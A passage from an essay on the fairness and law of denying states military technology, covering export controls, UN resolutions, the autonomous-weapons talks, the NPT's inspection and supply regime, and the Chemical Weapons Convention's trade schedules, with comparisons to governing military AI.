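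When a supplier persuades others to refuse as well, the buyer loses its alternatives. If five countries make a component and all five keep the same list of forbidden customers, the list works much like a law for those customers, though legally it is only five separate refusals. The customers' main complaint is then that they have no say, since they cannot bargain with one supplier against another and have no body to appeal to. If a powerful state used the threat of sanctions to make a smaller supplier join, that supplier can also object that it did not freely consent, even though it is now inside the group.

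A supplier group may still be better for weak states than powerful states acting alone. Buchanan and Keohane argue that powerful states are a greater threat to weak ones when they act outside any institution's constraints than when they dominate an institution. If a group publishes its criteria, an excluded state can at least argue about them.

When a state extends its export controls to goods made abroad, it also affects governments that have not themselves refused to supply anyone. In June 1982 the Reagan administration, trying to hinder a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe, extended its controls to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign firms using American technology under licence. The European Community protested that this violated international law. France ordered Dresser-France, an American-owned company on its territory, to deliver its compressors. The administration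 lifted the controls in November. A government normally regulates conduct on its own territory or by its own nationals. Whether it may also regulate a foreign company because of where that company's tools come from remains contested.

The American chip controls of October 2022 also extended to foreign factories, and a later US rule, since abandoned, sorted most of the world into tiers of access. In October 2025 China's commerce ministry also announced licence requirements for some foreign-made goods containing Chinese rare earths, then suspended them a month later for a year. Lack of consent is a serious complaint against such rules, but the state with the clearest right to make it is often the one where the factory is, because a foreign government is deciding what companies there may sell.

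Sabotage and force affect what the excluded state does on its own territory. The UN Charter forbids force against another state except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorisation. In June 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, a reactor under construction in Iraq, claiming self-defence against a future nuclear weapon. The Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the Charter. Sabotage through computer networks may fall short of force, but it can still violate the target's sovereignty. Some proposals for controlling advanced AI would nonetheless use sabotage. All three complaints apply fully to sabotage and force: the target never agreed to give up the technology, nobody heard its case, and it may lose buildings and lives as well as the chance to buy the technology.

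### When danger might justify acting without consent

A state's consent to a restriction matters less when its refusal endangers other people. Buchanan and Keohane give the example of a democratic state waging an unjust war, whose opposition would hardly discredit an institution set up to restrain such wars. Similarly, if a state is building a system that could kill large numbers of people abroad, who haven't consented to that danger, its refusal doesn't settle whether others may stop it.

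If a military AI system is too dangerous for a forty-first state to acquire, the forty that already have it need to explain why they may keep theirs. They can answer that each new holder adds another chance of accident, theft or reckless use, and that disarming the existing holders is impossible for now. This is a reasonable case for stopping the spread, but it doesn't show that the holders owe nothing in return. If they cite the danger to restrict others, they can hardly refuse all limits on themselves.

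Someone also has to judge how great the danger is, and governments get this wrong. The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003, citing weapons of mass destruction that Iraq turned out not to have. Such judgments would be harder for military AI because it is more difficult to verify. A government should therefore need stronger evidence for more harmful actions. Reasonable suspicion is enough to refuse to sell a shipment of chips, since a mistake leaves the buyer without the chips and the seller with less revenue. Bombing a data centre on the same suspicion would be very hard to defend.

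Security Council Resolution 1540 is the clearest example of a non-proliferation rule that binds all states without requiring each one's consent. The Council adopted it unanimously in April 2004, shortly after a network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan was exposed for selling nuclear technology to several states. The resolution requires every state to refrain from helping non-state actors get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to outlaw attempts by such actors to get them, and to maintain controls over related materials, including export controls. It also covers means of delivery, which it defines to include unmanned systems specially designed to carry these weapons. It would therefore cover an AI-guided drone built to spread a nerve agent, but not one built to carry an ordinary explosive charge.

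UN members had consented in a general way by agreeing under the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions. But that consent is remote, because a state that joined in 1960 did not have export-control laws in mind. Buchanan and Keohane see a similar weakness in long chains of delegation, where the original approval eventually has so little influence on the decision that it is merely nominal.

States complained about their lack of a say in 2004, when the fifteen members of the Security Council were writing laws for all the others. The five permanent members, each with a veto, were also the five recognised nuclear powers. Pakistan, which held one of the elected seats, questioned whether the Council should legislate in this way but voted in favour. States outside the Council could speak in an open debate before the vote but couldn't vote.

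Resolution 1540 has a better claim to fairness than most restrictions. It places the same duties on every state and targets non-state actors, which hardly any government wants to arm with a nuclear weapon. It also acknowledges that some states need help to carry it out, and it preserves the rights of states under the nuclear, chemical and biological treaties. But poorer states still have to set up and staff export-control systems for dangers that may seem remote to them.

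A similar resolution on military AI could probably win support if it dealt only with armed groups. A rule about which states may have military AI would be harder to pass, because the permanent members are developing it themselves and any one of them could veto a text that threatened its own programme or those of its partners.

### What states have said about access

China has taken the dispute about export restrictions to the UN General Assembly by sponsoring a series of resolutions, four of which the Assembly has adopted, in 2021, 2022, 2024 and 2026. According to the *Working Paper on UNGA Resolution "Promoting International Cooperation on Peaceful Uses"* (2024) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the resolutions aim to safeguard every member state's "legal and legitimate right to peaceful use of science and technology" while advancing non-proliferation.

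The first resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2021), passed by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions. The 2024 resolution of the same name passed by 105 to 53, with 24 abstentions. The opposition, mostly Western states that belong to the main supplier groups, stayed the same size. China gained 27 votes, while abstentions fell by eight and 19 more states took part. This suggests that the argument persuades states that were undecided or absent, but not the states that control the exports.

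The fourth resolution passed in early December 2026. Xinhua's *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向* (2026) quotes Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun linking the resolution to the rapid development of AI and a widening technological gap between North and South. Guo said that abusing export controls to build a "technological iron curtain" had no popular support. China is the main target of American chip controls, so it has a direct interest in this argument as well as a principled one.

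The General Assembly's request is narrower than the speeches. According to Yicai's *外交部：中方提交和平利用科技决议得到国际社会广泛支持* (2026), the latest text asks states to take practical steps to promote cooperation and to avoid restrictions that conflict with their own international obligations. A supplier that never promised to sell breaks no such obligation by refusing. General Assembly resolutions of this sort also aren't binding. They are more useful to China as evidence about legitimacy in the sociological sense, because they show how many governments are willing to object publicly. The Secretary-General has also collected national views on the subject, and the United Nations' *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2022) covers ways of identifying "undue" restrictions on exports to developing countries.

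These resolutions are about peaceful uses, so a ban on sales of autonomous weapons wouldn't conflict with them. A ban on chip sales might, because it would also affect universities and hospitals. Civilian AI is hard to tell from military AI, which creates a fairness problem as well as a verification problem. A supplier that cannot separate the two must either let some military use through or deny some civilians what they need.

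The Netherlands and South Korea have led a separate UN process on military AI. The United States supported their General Assembly resolution in 2024 but opposed its successor in 2025, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the American objection that the text risked "starting down the unwelcome and unhelpful path" of global governance. The resolution only called for discussion, including a three-day meeting in 2026. A government that controls some of the most important exports therefore opposed a forum where other states could discuss the rules.

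In November 2026, the same disagreement arose in a UN committee over a draft affirming the UN's role in bringing countries together on non-military AI. *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the draft passed by 79 votes to 57 after the United States and the European Union objected.

The states most likely to be excluded have their own concerns about the spread of military AI. During 2025, governments took part in consultations on military AI in Seoul, Geneva, Islamabad, Nairobi and New York. *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*, Afina's report for the UN's disarmament research institute, found that participants consistently worried about AI-enabled weapons spreading to armed groups, about dual-use technology and about the security of supply chains. They also described a digital divide in expertise, data and infrastructure that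 affects both how states see the risks and which forms of governance are open to them. Many preferred deliberating at the UN to joining initiatives outside it. A state can fear that insurgents will get armed drones and also object to a foreign supplier denying its army the software to stop them.

### Rules for every user: the autonomous weapons talks

The long-running talks on autonomous weapons differ from non-proliferation in seeking rules for every state that uses such weapons. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties, including Russia, China and the United States. The parties decide by consensus, so each has a voice and a veto.

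These talks have paid little attention to proliferation and access. In 2019 the parties adopted eleven guiding principles. One is that states developing or acquiring weapons in this area should consider the risks of proliferation and of terrorist groups getting them. Another is that measures under the convention should not hamper progress in, or access to, peaceful uses of intelligent autonomous technology. Neither principle specifies who may have the weapons, and the first leaves the precautions to the states that have or want them. China later raised the concern about peaceful access in its resolutions, which object to export controls.

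The General Assembly has continued to address proliferation. In November 2025, one of its committees voted for a text that warned of proliferation "including to unauthorized recipients and non-State actors", with 156 states in favour and only five opposed, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports that the number in favour had risen to 163 a year later.

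The experts' group under the convention spent 30 days in formal meetings between 2024 and 2026, and on 4 September 2026 it agreed on elements for a possible instrument. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised them a few days later at a meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The elements cover a description of the weapons, the application of the laws of war, human judgment and control, ways of reducing risk during a weapon's life, and responsibility for a weapon's use. He did not list proliferation or access to peaceful technology as headings.

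Although states agreed on these elements, they disagreed about what to do with them. In the United Nations transcript, Russia saw no "convincing arguments" for new preventive restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and warned that "another deliberative mandate will not solve any outstanding issues". Britain called the convention "uniquely suited" to the work and hoped to preserve the consensus. China wanted a mandate that everyone could accept.

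The parties met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide the next step. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol, and Pakistan said the decision "makes or breaks the credibility of this convention". The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to the legal news service Jurist. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law covered the weapons.

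Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was weakened. By Thursday evening all its main terms had alternative wordings beside them, such as "consider and formulate" for "negotiate". On Friday the text became a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday it still called for negotiating an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions", but Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to "negotiate". By 3:30 the states had dropped both and agreed to "elaborate" an instrument. Løvold's publisher, Lex International, campaigns for binding rules, but ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) gives a similar account of the outcome.

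The experts' group will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028 without a mandate for a binding treaty, and the parties will decide afterwards whether the instrument should be binding. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, told reporters that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement", and the Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, defended it as a step forward.

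The three complaints of excluded states had little force in the Geneva talks, because the rules would have applied to everyone, any state could join the convention, and no party could be outvoted. This did not secure the major powers' agreement, however. Supplier controls draw objections from states that cannot get a technology, but suppliers can act despite these objections because they need nobody's agreement to stop selling. When rules apply to every user, the objections come from states that have the technology, or expect to, and want to remain free to use it. In Geneva, those objections were enough to prevent a mandate.

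The majority could avoid the convention's consensus rule by writing a treaty elsewhere, as supporters of the landmine ban did in 1997. Løvold thinks they will now have to. But Russia and the United States could refuse to join, and under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention the treaty would not bind them.

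## The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

Any state may join the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, but the treaty sets different duties for the five members allowed to keep nuclear weapons and the rest, which must forgo them. Emery‑Xu and colleagues regard non-proliferation, combined with norms on how holders use their weapons, as the only multilateral approach with a strong precedent for governing a powerful military technology.

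### The bargain

Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. That covers the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. The UN's disarmament office publishes the full text as UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. Its main provisions are these:

- Article I forbids the five to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or to help other states make them.
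- Article II forbids all other members to make or acquire them.
- Article III requires those other members to accept inspections, which the treaty calls safeguards, by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna.
- Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to share equipment and knowledge for it.
- Article VI commits every member to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and towards nuclear disarmament.

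The treaty defines the duties of its non-nuclear members more exactly than those of the five nuclear-weapon states. A non-nuclear member must bring its inspection agreement into force within eighteen months of starting to negotiate it. The disarmament obligation in Article VI has no deadline, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's guide *Understanding the Text of the Treaty* calls it "vague and undefined". The non-nuclear members can't tighten this obligation on their own, because Article VIII gives each of the five a veto over amendments.

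The treaty also affects states that never joined. Members may not supply nuclear material, or equipment made specially for processing it, to any non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material is under safeguards. India first tested a device in 1974, so by the treaty's definition it is a non-nuclear-weapon state and could join only by disarming.

### How inspections and supply controls work together

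A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are hard to make. Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment plants raise that share, usually to 3–5% for power reactors and typically to about 90% for weapons. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and chemists have to separate it from the spent fuel. A state that wants a bomb must therefore obtain one of these materials, and inspectors can weigh and sample both.

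Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes how inspectors use this. Each state declares how much nuclear material it has and where it keeps it. Inspectors measure the material, check the layout of each plant and keep it under surveillance between visits. They can then calculate how much is missing:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

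If a plant starts with 1,000 kg of uranium, receives 500 kg, ships out 400 kg and has 1,070 kg left, 30 kg is unaccounted for. No measurement is exact, so inspectors must judge whether a gap is larger than the likely error. The IAEA (2025) reports more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities in 2024.

This accounting can reveal that a state has diverted declared material, but it doesn't cover plants the state never declared. Supply controls partly fill that gap. If exporters refuse to sell centrifuge parts without safeguards, a state that wants a secret plant has to develop the parts itself, which takes longer, or buy them through front companies, which creates transactions that intelligence agencies can try to trace.

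According to a history of Iraq's nuclear programme on exportcontrols.info, the CIA estimated in the 1990s that, if sanctions and inspections ended, Iraq would need five to seven years to produce enough material for a bomb, but less than one year if it obtained the material illegally abroad. By that estimate, the lack of material alone would delay Iraq by at least four years, even though it still had thousands of nuclear scientists and technicians.

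Libya's purchases helped to expose its programme. According to Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, Western intelligence agencies were well informed about Libya's dealings with A. Q. Khan's smuggling network. In October 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which publicly gave up its programme two months later. But the agencies had missed the drawings and instructions for a bomb that Libya had also received. Kelley, who inspected the programme for the IAEA, recalls that everyone was surprised to find them.

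### Iraq, South Africa and the Additional Protocol

Iraq was a member of the treaty and had agreed to declare all its nuclear material and facilities. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with a Security Council mandate and almost unlimited access uncovered a large secret weapons programme. American aircraft had bombed a fertiliser plant at Al Qaim on the third night of the war because the United States suspected nuclear work there. The plant was a major undeclared producer of refined uranium ore. Kelley notes that the United States knew this and the IAEA did not. According to an IAEA account of the inspections, national sources held what little information was available on Iraq's secret work before the war.

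Having fewer countries to suspect would not have fixed this, because inspectors already visited Iraq regularly. But they went only where Iraq had declared material, and the governments that suspected other sites did not share what they knew.

Supply controls also had a side effect in Iraq, where foreign intelligence agencies were looking for centrifuges and largely missed another method Iraq was using to enrich uranium. This was electromagnetic separation, which the United States had used in the Second World War and then abandoned as inefficient. It takes huge magnets and a great deal of electricity, but exporters controlled few of the parts.

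Iraq also planned to use declared material for a weapon. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) describes a crash programme, begun after the invasion of Kuwait in August 1990, to extract highly enriched uranium from safeguarded reactor fuel. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* reports that Iraq planned to let the IAEA complete its routine inspection in November 1990, then divert the uranium and have it ready for a weapon by April 1991. The accounting would have exposed the diversion at the next inspection, but by then Iraq might have had a bomb.

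The Additional Protocol of May 1997 was the main response. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Additional Protocol Adopted* explains that the Protocol expands the information and access that a state must give inspectors. Inspectors already had the right to demand a "special inspection" of a suspicious site, but Kelley writes that the agency had in practice lost this right by almost never using it, since such a demand could set off a major crisis. The Protocol makes it more routine to request access to undeclared places.

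The Additional Protocol is voluntary, though. At the end of 2024, 137 of 188 non-nuclear-armed states had both a full safeguards agreement and the Protocol, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. For that year, the IAEA could conclude that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in only 75 states. Energy Jobline (2025) reports that the agency was still evaluating another 61 for undeclared activities, and that its conclusion for 31 states without the Protocol covered only declared material. Brazil's 2008 defence strategy ruled out further restrictions of this kind until the nuclear states had made progress on disarmament, so a complaint about fairness directly reduced what inspectors could see.

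Baker finds no known major failure of the system where the Protocol applies. This evidence is encouraging but modest, because few states are known to have attempted serious violations, and a successful violation might still be secret.

Inspectors missed South Africa's arsenal for a different reason. The country was not a member of the treaty during its weapons programme, so building seven nuclear devices did not violate it. The IAEA had the right to inspect only three facilities, and the weapons work took place elsewhere. Other governments had suspicions. In 1977 Soviet and American satellites photographed what looked like a test site in the Kalahari, but nobody had the right to inspect it.

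South Africa joined the treaty in 1991, declared a large stock of highly enriched uranium, and announced in 1993 that it had built and dismantled nuclear weapons. It invited inspectors to any site connected with the programme and granted all their requests to visit others. Checking its account took about 30 working days in the field, and Kelley was the only weapons engineer on the IAEA's payroll who could do it. Even with this cooperation, the agency did not formally conclude until 2010 that all of South Africa's nuclear material was in peaceful use or otherwise accounted for. Inspectors gained this access when South Africa decided that membership was in its interest, after years of sanctions and an arms embargo had failed to secure it.

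### Pakistan, Israel and North Korea

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty. All three have nuclear weapons, though Israel neither confirms nor denies having them. The IAEA's agreement with each country covers only particular items. These items are usually inspected because a foreign supplier insisted on it. Kelley points out that such an agreement leaves the rest of a state's nuclear activities uninspected, even when they openly support a weapons programme.

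France supplied Israel's reactor at Dimona in the late 1950s, so the treaty came too late to deny Israel the means to build nuclear weapons. Pakistan's programme accelerated after India's 1974 test, using centrifuge designs that Khan had taken from his job in the Netherlands. His network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Pakistan, which suppliers had tried to exclude, thus became a supplier to states that the original exporters would have refused.

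North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but let inspectors in only in 1992. Their samples indicated that it had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. In 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection, and North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. It suspended the withdrawal after talks with the United States, left in 2003, and tested a bomb in 2006. Article X lets a state withdraw without other members' consent, on three months' notice, if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. Inspectors had caught the violation more than a decade before the test, but other states lacked an effective way to respond.

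### The exemption for India

India refused to sign in 1968 because it considered the treaty discriminatory. In 1988, it proposed a plan to eliminate all nuclear weapons by 2010. In 1998, after India had tested more weapons, Jaswant Singh, who became foreign minister later that year, called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid" in an article for Foreign Affairs. India's complaint doesn't depend on whether it was sincere in campaigning for disarmament while preparing its own arsenal, which can be doubted, because the treaty distinguishes nuclear-weapon states from all others only by the date of their first test, not by their conduct.

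The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates export controls among the main nuclear exporters, was formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear test. India had made the plutonium for the test in a research reactor that Canada supplied for peaceful purposes. In 1992 the group's members agreed to supply only those non-nuclear-weapon states that accepted safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, which shut India out of most nuclear trade.

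In September 2008, under strong American pressure, the group exempted India from this rule. India promised to separate its civilian and military facilities, put the civilian ones under IAEA safeguards, sign an Additional Protocol, continue its voluntary halt to testing and follow the group's export rules. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the states that wanted stricter conditions, such as an end to trade if India tested again, but the final text did not make this automatic.

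The exemption allowed India to buy uranium and reactors, and India placed 14 of its 22 power reactors, existing and planned, under safeguards. But inspectors still had no access to its weapons programme, and critics argued that imported fuel would free India's own uranium for bombs. India had also agreed to follow the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules but remained outside the group. It applied for membership in 2016, and China objected that members should belong to the NPT.

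India's exemption did more damage to consistency. Non-nuclear members had given up the bomb partly in return for nuclear trade, and India now had both. Pakistan asked for similar treatment and didn't get it. Supporters of the exemption correctly replied that India had a far better record on exports, but the group had exempted one named country instead of setting criteria that any outsider could meet, so Pakistan had no conditions to work towards. China later sold Pakistan more reactors, citing an agreement it had made before joining the group.

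### Disarmament, the ban treaty and the 2026 conference

In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely, which ended any chance of making its renewal depend on disarmament. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. But Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) lists recent setbacks to disarmament: China's accelerating build-up, a planned French expansion, American threats to resume testing, and the expiry of New START without a replacement.

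Frustration over Article VI led to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), which 122 states voted to adopt in 2017. It forbids every member to make, possess, host, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, so it removes the distinction India objected to. It came into force in January 2021, but Kelley saw no sign that any nuclear-armed state would join. Almost all its members had already renounced nuclear weapons under the NPT. Its supporters hope that it will stigmatise the weapons over time, but so far it has not reduced the number of nuclear-armed states. Perera (2026), in *TPNW First Review Conference 2026*, reports that members took nine decisions by consensus at their first review conference, which was easier because no nuclear-armed state was a member.

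NPT members review the treaty every five years, and on 22 May 2026 they failed to agree on a final document for the third time in a row. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) traces the immediate cause to one sentence: "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons." Diplomats said the American delegation insisted on keeping language critical of Iran. Iran rejected this language and objected that the text no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded facilities.

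Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes that such conferences should not focus on regional issues. But even without the dispute over Iran, the draft offered the non-nuclear states little. According to Chatham House, the five nuclear states forced the removal of calls for them to begin disarmament negotiations, or even to pursue discussions urgently. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) records that the draft also dropped the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle the five to keep their weapons indefinitely. A reference to maintaining human control over nuclear weapons was also removed. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, stressed that members' legal obligations remain, but told the nuclear states they were wrong to assume that others would meet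 theirs regardless.

The attacks on Iran also damaged verification. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's governing board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, and Israel attacked the next day. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran then had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, nearly all of which the agency had verified. That contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, enough for roughly ten bombs after further enrichment, by the agency's measure of 25 kg per bomb. The inspectors left for their safety, Iran suspended cooperation, and by June 2026 the agency could no longer give the stockpile's size or location. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reports that Iranian politicians were discussing withdrawal in November. They could point out that Israel had stayed outside the treaty, kept its weapons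 free of inspection and bombed sites that Iran had opened to inspectors.

### What the non-nuclear states gain

Non-nuclear states receive promises from each other as well as from the five nuclear-weapon states, which makes the bargain look better for them. BASIC's *A Broken Bargain?* describes this exchange among non-nuclear states as a collective-security logic. Argentina and Brazil, for example, both had secret nuclear programmes in the 1980s, and each was better off once the other stopped. In 1991 they set up a joint agency to inspect each other's facilities, and both later joined the NPT.

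The treaty's membership suggests that most governments find the exchange worthwhile. The United Nations counts 191 parties, while Wan (2026), in *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference*, counts 190, depending on whether North Korea's withdrawal is accepted. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine states have them today, and NTI's *Risky Business* credits the treaty and the institutions around it with preventing a world of 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states.

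The treaty doesn't account for the whole difference. Those forecasts may have been too high, and American protection gave allies such as West Germany and Japan another reason not to build a bomb. Still, going without a bomb is much safer under a treaty that lets states check that their neighbours are doing the same, even if the five nuclear-weapon states never disarm.

### Nuclear material and the inputs to AI

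The nuclear system depends on a scarce material, and advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI. Both come from a few large, expensive plants, and inspectors can count both. This accounting does not work for the other inputs to AI. An inventory would reveal the theft of 25 kg of enriched uranium, but not the copying of a model's weights, because the original stays in place. Emery‑Xu and colleagues add that specialists handle nuclear inputs, whereas ordinary people use AI on ordinary devices.

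Nuclear work also leaves measurable signatures. Inspectors can wipe a surface and find microscopic particles that show undeclared activity, and Baker describes a network of 300 sensor stations that detect nuclear tests from afar. Heat and power use can reveal a large data centre, but not whether it is training a targeting system or a translation tool. A laboratory can test a finished model without producing any signal outside the building.

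Fujimoto and Benz, drawing on an article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, point out that private companies lead in AI, whereas governments built nuclear weapons. Company ownership doesn't rule out verification, since nuclear inspectors also visit commercial plants. But a state that signed an AI agreement would need domestic laws to bind companies whose interests may differ from its own. AI also changes faster than nuclear weapons did. The NPT's dividing line has stayed at 1 January 1967 for more than half a century, while a line based on the power of an AI system might be out of date before negotiators agreed on it.

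Article IV, which covers peaceful nuclear energy, may be the hardest part of the bargain to copy. A country can get electricity from a reactor using imported low-enriched fuel, which can't make a bomb, without owning an enrichment plant. The separation between peaceful and military uses isn't perfect, since South Africa kept hundreds of kilograms of weapon-usable uranium for making medical isotopes under inspection. AI agreements modelled on the NPT could offer access to a model, without its weights, as the equivalent of peaceful nuclear energy. But the same access that helps a hospital schedule operations can also help an army schedule strikes. The supplier would therefore have to monitor what customers do with the model, and could cut them off at any time.

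Baker is fairly optimistic about verifying rules on AI training that uses thousands of specialised chips. Nearly all states agreed to disclose their nuclear energy sites, and the two superpowers even disclosed the locations of their nuclear weapon bases, so states might agree to disclose data centres too. The main technical requirement is a way to inspect chips without exposing their data and software. The nuclear precedent for such inspections is mixed. Between 1996 and 2002, American, Russian and IAEA experts tested devices that could check a warhead's material without showing inspectors its design. Kelley reports that the participants declared the project a success but never put it into practice, because they judged the risk of leaks to non-nuclear states too high.

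Baker also recommends starting with an incomplete system that states can strengthen later, because every strong nuclear inspection system grew out of a weaker one. The Additional Protocol strengthened nuclear safeguards only after Iraq had come close to building a bomb under the old rules.

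## The Chemical Weapons Convention and its trade rules for non-parties

Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, forbids every member to develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and members that had them must destroy them. Unlike the nuclear treaty, the convention has no privileged class of holders, and the United States and Russia, which had the largest stocks, accepted the same ban as everyone else. A state that stays outside has no duty under the treaty to disarm, but members may not sell it certain chemicals until it joins.

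### Three schedules of chemicals

Many ingredients of chemical weapons also have civilian uses. The treaty therefore lists chemicals in three schedules, by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. Rautenbach and Kumar describe the rules for each schedule in *Chemical Weapons Convention*. Both work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body in The Hague that verifies compliance.

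| | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Civilian use** | Little or none | Some, but not in large commercial quantities | Often in large commercial quantities |
| **Examples** | Sarin, ricin, mustard gas | Thiodiglycol (textile dyeing), DMMP (flame retardant) | Phosgene (plastics), triethanolamine (cosmetics, cement) |
| **Trade between members** | Only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, with 30 days' notice from both governments; no state may hold more than one tonne in all | No general limit on quantity; annual reports | No general limit on quantity; annual reports |
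| **Sales to non-parties** | Forbidden | Forbidden since 29 April 2000 | Allowed with an end-use certificate |

In an end-use certificate, the buyer's government promises that the chemicals will serve only permitted purposes and will not be passed on to another country. The certificate also states the quantities, the uses, and the names and addresses of the users. Until April 2000 a certificate was enough for Schedule 2 chemicals too, which gave non-parties three years to join before they lost access to those chemicals. The OPCW has no right to inspect a non-party, so it can't check whether the government keeps its promise.

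Suppose a textile factory in Brazil, which is a member of the treaty, dyes cloth with thiodiglycol, a chemical that can also be used to make mustard gas. The treaty lets the factory import as much as it needs from a German manufacturer. Both governments include the sale in their annual reports. If the factory uses more than a tonne a year, Brazil must declare the factory to the OPCW, and if it uses more than ten tonnes, inspectors may visit.

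An identical factory in Egypt, a non-party, can't buy thiodiglycol from Germany or any other member, whatever its government promises. It may still import consumer goods that contain the chemical, and products with only a small proportion of it. It can also buy triethanolamine if the Egyptian government issues a certificate. If Egypt joined, the ban on thiodiglycol would no longer apply to it, but it would have to declare and destroy any chemical weapons it has and open its industry to inspectors.

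Egypt has less reason to complain about this than India had about the nuclear treaty, because it can end the restriction by joining on the same terms as Germany, and would then have a vote. The factory owner has more reason to complain, having lost a supplier because of a decision that only the government could make. The schedules limit this harm by sparing the chemicals that industry uses most. Some proposals for AI agreements would instead cut off all sales of advanced chips to countries outside the agreement, although chips have a very large civilian market.

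### Declarations, inspections and trade reports

Each member declares, initially and then every year, its scheduled chemicals, the plants that handle them, and many other plants that make organic chemicals. Inspectors visit some of these plants to check the declarations. OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session* (2025) gives a total of 200 industry inspections for 2025, with 210 planned for 2026 and 241 for 2027. These routine inspections cover only what states have declared.

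Challenge inspections are meant for everything else. Under Article IX, any member can demand an inspection of any place in another member's territory, and the accused state can't refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The accused state may cover equipment or restrict access to some rooms to protect unrelated secrets, a practice called managed access. It must let inspectors into the site within 108 hours of their arrival in the country.

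No member has ever demanded a challenge inspection. A government would need to be fairly sure where the weapons were before demanding one, because an inspection that found nothing would embarrass it and might help clear a state that was cheating. The four and a half days that can pass before inspectors gain access are also long enough to move a few barrels. The longer the right goes unused, the more hostile the first demand will look, which is roughly what happened to special inspections under the nuclear treaty.

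Members have preferred milder steps. In 2025, Benin, Chad and Mauritania used another part of Article IX to ask Sudan to clarify allegations that chemical weapons had been used in its civil war. Sudan answered, and the states began a dialogue under the Executive Council. The OPCW's staff could do little more than monitor the allegations, because they have no authority to open a case themselves.

Trade reports are a less confrontational way to notice a problem. Each member reports how much of each Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemical it bought from and sold to every other country, and the OPCW compares the buyer's figures with the seller's. If Germany reports selling 60 tonnes of thiodiglycol to a member that reports buying only 40, the missing 20 tonnes may have gone to a plant that the buyer's government never declared. The OPCW writes to both governments and asks them to compare records.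 Hiding the purchase would require the seller's government to falsify its figures too.

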